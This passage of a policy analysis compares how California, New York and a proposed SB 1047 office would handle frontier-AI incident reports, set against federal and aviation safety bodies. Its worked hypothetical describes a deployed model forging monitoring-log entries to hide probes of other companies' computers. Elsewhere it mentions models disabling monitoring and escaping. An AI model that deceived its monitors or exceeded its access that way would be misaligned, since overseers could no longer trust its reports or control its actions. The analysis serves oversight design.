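The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. By then, there was almost no chance of passing an AI bill before the midterm elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published by Semafor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, though members can reintroduce it.

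Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as an opportunity for a moderate law.

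This makes it less likely that Congress will abolish the state duties without replacing them. Trump would be unlikely to sign a strict federal law that left the states free to add to it. The obvious compromise is the one in the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state reporting duties with a federal one. Cal OES and DIGIT could lose most of their AI work under such a law, even if safety advocates otherwise liked it.

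### One federal office or several state ones

The best argument for a single federal recipient is access to classified intelligence. If a developer reported the theft of a model's weights, federal officials could compare the report with intelligence on foreign hackers. Two employees at Cal OES generally could not, although the FBI's representative at Cal-CSIC might help. CAISI also has experience evaluating models, and one national office would not have to compete with three states for the few specialists willing to work in government.

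OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the most important safety problems will be national and often international. The company wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would benefit from having fewer regulators, but it is right that an incident at a company with users everywhere concerns more than one state.

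Analysts disagree about how much trouble the separate state laws cause. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) says New York's law creates "more friction, not more coherence", but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says it harmonizes with California's rules. On incident reporting, the evidence so far supports Carnegie's view, because the two states' definitions match and a developer can write one report that meets New York's deadline and file it in both states.

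The argument for the state offices is that they exist while, as Governor Hochul said when she signed the RAISE Act, "the federal government lags behind" (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). Since then, Trump has signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call's Mollenkamp reported in June. A voluntary review does not oblige a company to report an incident. In July his administration was considering a national watchdog to vet frontier models, modeled on the industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers. The watchdog's funding was unclear, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

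A federal office could have the same weaknesses as the state offices. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary no power to subpoena documents and no funding. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which neither state can do, but the secretary might have to decide based on what the developer had volunteered. The commentary also warns that if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, the ban on state duties could remain in force, in which case developers would not have to report to anyone.

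Federal expertise is a good reason to send reports to the federal government, which both states already allow. It is a weaker reason to stop the states from receiving them, because a developer can send the same document to both a federal office and DIGIT, as New York's equivalence clause requires.

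## The three designs compared with established safety regulators

Cal OES, DIGIT and the Frontier Model Division reflect different ideas about who in state government should handle a warning from an AI company. The table's entries for the Division come from the July 2024 text of SB 1047, the last version to include it.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT | Frontier Model Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it make a developer answer questions? | Not under SB 53; a general state law might help | By adopting a regulation, or perhaps by subpoena under the Financial Services Law | No express power |
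| Can it write rules? | Only to accept federal reporting rules | Yes, mainly about what developers report and publish | Yes, on the compute threshold; its safety guidance would not have been binding |
| Can it fine a developer? | No | Only over registration and unpaid charges | No |
| Staff | 2 positions for SB 53 | 1 full-time hire announced by September 2026, plus help from other DFS staff | Perhaps 20 to 40, including the board's staff |
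| Yearly budget | $618,000 | Not announced | $5 million to $10 million, including the board |
| Source of money | State budget | Charges on large developers | Fees on developers |
| Independence | Part of the governor's office | Reports to a superintendent whom the governor appoints | Under a board of five: three members chosen by the governor, two by legislative leaders |
| What the public learns | Yearly totals, without company names | Yearly totals, without company names, if the report becomes public | Individual incident reports, without company names |

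*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) says the two states' laws differ in "minor but meaningful ways". That fairly describes developers' duties, but the offices differ much more. DIGIT can ask for more information without new legislation. The Division would have had far more people than either existing office and would have told the public more. Cal OES's main advantage is that it has been accepting reports since January 2026.

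Fees on developers give an agency only limited independence, because the legislature still controls the spending. The governor also has strong influence in each of the three designs. The Division's board would have reduced that influence the most, though the governor would still have picked a majority of its members.

The most serious weakness, shown in the table's first row, is that none of the three designs gives officials a clear right to see a developer's records.

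### One incident in each system

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large frontier developer finds false entries in the company's monitoring logs. A model that customers in both states already use has been writing them for three weeks, concealing its probes of other companies' computers. Nobody was testing the model for deception. By 9 a.m. the company has concluded that the behavior materially raised catastrophic risk, because the same method could hide a large cyberattack. Nobody is hurt, and there is no imminent danger to life.

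The last column imagines that the July 2024 text of SB 1047 had become law and never changed.

| | Cal OES | DIGIT | Frontier Model Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the report due? | Tuesday, March 16 | Thursday, March 4, at 9 a.m. | Thursday, March 4, at 9 a.m. **Uncertain:** the company could dispute that this was a reportable incident |
| Who reads it? | Probably one of the two SB 53 employees, perhaps with a Cal-CSIC analyst | DIGIT's staff | The Division's staff |
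| What may they ask? | Anything, but SB 53 does not make the company answer | Anything, but the company must answer only if a regulation or subpoena requires it | Anything. **Uncertain:** the bill did not settle whether the company had to answer |
| What may they order? | Nothing | Nothing, unless DIGIT has a rule requiring a follow-up report | Nothing |
| Who can penalize the company? | The attorney general, if the company broke the law | The attorney general, if the company broke the law | The attorney general. **Uncertain:** the deception might itself be evidence of a violation |
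| When does the public learn of it? | In a yearly total due January 1, 2028 | In a yearly total due January 1, 2028, if someone publishes it | In an anonymized report. **Uncertain:** the bill set no date for it |

In New York, a DIGIT official could call the company's named contact on the day the report arrived. Unless the office had already adopted a rule on follow-up reports, the official would have only the few sentences in the report and the contact's phone number.

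The dates assume that the company finds the false entries and understands them on the same morning, but investigations usually take longer. If the engineer strongly suspected deception on March 1 but the company confirmed it only on March 22, New York's deadline would probably still be March 4, because a reasonable belief is enough to trigger it. The company could argue that it "discovered" the incident on March 22, which would give it until April 6 to tell Cal OES.

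#### Whether anyone could punish the company

The deception alone would not put the developer in violation of the two laws in force by then. But if the company's framework committed it to suspending any model that evaded monitoring, and the company kept selling this one, either state could sue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. A company might use this right to blame a customer's instructions, though the argument would not excuse a missing report.

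SB 1047 would have given the state a more direct case, because it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Three weeks of undetected deception would have been some evidence that this model posed such a risk. The company could have replied that one failed safeguard does not make a risk unreasonable, and a court would have had to decide, since the bill did not define "unreasonable".

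The event also might not have met SB 1047's definition of an incident. One part covered a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user". If a customer had asked the model to find security flaws, and the model hid its work from the monitors to finish the job, the company could say that the behavior served a request. It would have a weaker argument under the part about a critical failure of technical controls, but it could still dispute that the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm.

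The final, August 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had no Division, so the attorney general would have read the report. The bill would also have made the company keep records of its pre-release tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An investigator could have used those records to check whether the tests should have caught the deception. Without harm or imminent danger, though, the attorney general could probably have sought only a court order.

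#### When outsiders might find out

The August text did not provide for publishing incident reports. It exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, but not incident reports, so a journalist could have requested this one from the attorney general. The office might have refused under another exemption, such as the one for investigations.

Under the current laws, the first public sign of what happened in March might come when the company fixes the model. If the retraining counted as a substantial modification, the company would have to publish a new transparency report when it released the new version. The report would not have to mention the March events, so a careful reader might notice a new test for log tampering without learning why the company had added it.

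### Bodies that do parts of the same job

Several established bodies receive safety reports, test AI models or investigate accidents, but none has exactly the task that California gave Cal OES. The staff and budget figures below are from 2024 and 2025, except for the aviation reporting system's budget.

| Body | Main work | Staff | Yearly budget | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervises developers of general-purpose AI | More than 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Documents, access to models and corrective measures |
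| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and researches their risks | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million | Nothing; companies cooperate by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and develops standards | Roughly a few dozen | About $10 million | Nothing; companies cooperate by agreement |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Collects and analyzes reports from pilots and other aviation workers | A small team, mostly contractors | About $2 million in the late 1990s | Nothing; reporting is voluntary |
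| US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigates transportation accidents | About 400 | About $140 million | Records, testimony and physical evidence |

The EU AI Office is the closest to a full regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate the developer's model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to supply information. The office has more than 125 staff, compared with Cal OES's two, but they also work on policy, research funding and the adoption of AI across 27 countries.

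Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. A voluntary code that most of the largest developers have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers have not reported as reliably as the office's powers might suggest. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes the unreliable reporting partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. The invented incident might also fall outside the duty, because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened.

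The British institute and CAISI have no comparable powers. They test models, sometimes before release, with developers' agreement. Developers get free specialist testing and early warning of weaknesses, and they can withdraw if the arrangement stops suiting them. Neither body's main job is to receive incident reports, so their staff numbers are a better guide to how many people it takes to test models than to how many it takes to read reports about them.

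NASA's system, which dates from 1976, has a smaller formal role than any of the others. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, now about 100,000 a year. Its analysts, many of them retired from the same jobs, read the accounts, remove identifying details, warn the aviation authorities about hazards and put a selection in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

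The NTSB investigates aviation accidents. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Its investigators can enter the site, interview witnesses and issue subpoenas, but they cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The board publishes its evidence and conclusions, then recommends changes to companies and regulators. The secretary of transportation must formally answer any recommendation within 90 days.

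### Can a reporting office stay small if others investigate?

Aviation supports the idea that it can. NASA's system has always needed far fewer staff than the NTSB because its analysts don't have to establish who is telling the truth. If several pilots report misreading the same runway sign, the analysts can alert the FAA, which can then inspect the sign.

But the law requires operators to notify the NTSB directly, so it doesn't depend on NASA to forward reports, and it can investigate even if nobody has broken a rule. Neither state has an equivalent. In the invented case, neither attorney general would have an obvious reason to investigate a developer that reported on time and kept its promises.

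The lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in shows that a state can investigate an AI incident without help from its reporting office. California's lawyers are trying to prove that OpenAI broke the law, which gives the company good reason to defend itself, whereas an NTSB investigator mainly wants to know why an accident happened. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has somewhat less to fear from cooperating.

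Private auditors could do some of the work of the missing investigators. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two bills that California passed in 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organizations that audit AI developers, with criteria for approving them due by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor, but they have some incentive to do so because a court may consider an SB 813 audit if someone sues over harm from their AI. However, auditors check a company at a time agreed in advance, so they may not be there in the week after a model disables its monitoring.

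Two people at Cal OES might therefore be enough if another body received its own notice of serious incidents and had to investigate them. SB 53 does not require anyone to investigate. After the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents".

### What a report is worth if nobody can question it

NASA's experience is partly evidence that reports can be useful even when the agency doesn't question the people who wrote them. Most of NASA's reports lead to no conversation with the writer, and none can lead to a subpoena, but their number makes them useful. One pilot's complaint about a confusing instruction proves little, but 50 similar complaints from different crews are hard to dismiss. DFS used its 74 ransomware reports in much the same way.

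A state AI office will not have that advantage because it will receive only a few incident reports a year. It has to learn as much as possible from each one, as the NTSB does after a crash, and a "short and plain statement" of the incident is a poor starting point for that.

Even NASA's analysts sometimes telephone the reporter with questions before they remove the identifying details, and they know enough about flying to ask useful ones. The reporter has little to lose by answering, whereas a developer that answered Cal OES would have no promise of leniency. Promising leniency might be unwise for AI, where the reporter is a large company rather than a tired pilot. A waiver of penalties could let the company escape the consequences of a reckless decision by reporting it promptly. Lawmakers could limit the waiver to late or incomplete paperwork, or to incidents the company had tried seriously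 to prevent.

Expertise can partly make up for a lack of legal power. The British institute has no right to enter a laboratory, but developers give it access partly because its staff find weaknesses the developers want to know about. A reporting office with respected specialists might also get fuller answers. Two employees whom a company regarded as clerks probably would not, especially during a crisis, when the company's engineers are busy and its lawyers are cautious.

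The EU AI Office has staff who can question developers and the legal power to compel answers, yet LawAI found that some incidents went unreported. Staff cannot follow up on incidents they do not know about, so a clear definition of what companies must report may matter as much as the number of staff who review the reports.

### Where the comparison is unfair

Raw staff numbers make the state agencies look worse than they are. The NTSB investigates more than 1,000 aviation accidents a year, as well as train, ship, truck and pipeline accidents, so its ratio of staff to cases is not a sensible target for an office that oversees a handful of developers. The UK institute's budget pays for original research and outside grants as well as tests.

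Cal OES would have far more money per document than NASA's system had. If developers send it 32 internal-use summaries and 12 incident reports a year, as assumed earlier, its $618,000 comes to about $14,000 per document. NASA's system handled about 30,000 reports a year in the late 1990s for around $70 each, or perhaps $140 in today's money. But a specialist might need weeks to judge whether retraining has stopped a model from deceiving its monitors, whereas a report of a missed radio call takes minutes to read.

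The national bodies also reduce what each state needs in-house. California and New York do not each have to build their own laboratory if CAISI will test models for them, and both could consult university scientists. However, neither state can require CAISI or the developer to take part in testing.

California's own estimates, such as the one for the Division, are a fairer comparison because they cover the cost of similar work in the same state. In January, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would have created a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected annual costs in the tens of millions of dollars, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. Even $10 million would be 16 times what Cal OES has for SB 53, although the commission would have regulated companies, while Cal OES mostly reads what they send.

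An office that reads reports and asks good questions would fall somewhere in between. It would need people who understand machine learning, computer security and biology, an experienced investigator and a lawyer, with enough staff to cover holidays and emergencies. Ten people would cost about $2.3 million a year at the rate California's Department of Technology estimated for technical staff in 2024. Specialists in frontier models might well cost more.

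### Transparency as a starting point

Another objection to these comparisons is that they use a standard the states' laws were never meant to meet. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 study by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, a state should make companies disclose how they manage risks and hold them to their own commitments before trying to tell them how to build a safe model.

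Many lawmakers seem to agree. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds signs of a consensus on frontier AI built around published safety frameworks. A bill in Michigan follows the same approach. Bailey's argument is strongest for the frameworks, because a state that had written detailed safety tests into law in 2024 would probably be enforcing the wrong ones by now.

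This argument defends the incident reporting rules less well. The list of events that developers must report is a prescriptive rule, and it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened within seven months of the list taking effect. If the technology moves too fast for legislatures, that is a reason to let an agency update the list, as New York has partly done with DIGIT.

The argument from speed does not count against investigators either. The NTSB needs access to the evidence after an aircraft fails. It does not write aviation rules or need to predict how the next aircraft will fail. A state could give an AI office the same access to evidence without setting any technical standards.

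To hold companies to their commitments, someone must also be able to check whether they comply. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and LaRoche notes that it is the only one of the three states whose frontier law does so. In California and New York, outsiders can check a company's framework only against the company's other publications.

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues makes a more demanding case for starting with transparency. It argues that rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. By that standard, a reporting office has to do more than store what it receives. If the hypothetical case of deception reached California's legislature only as part of an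 annual total, lawmakers would not learn which rule might have prevented it.
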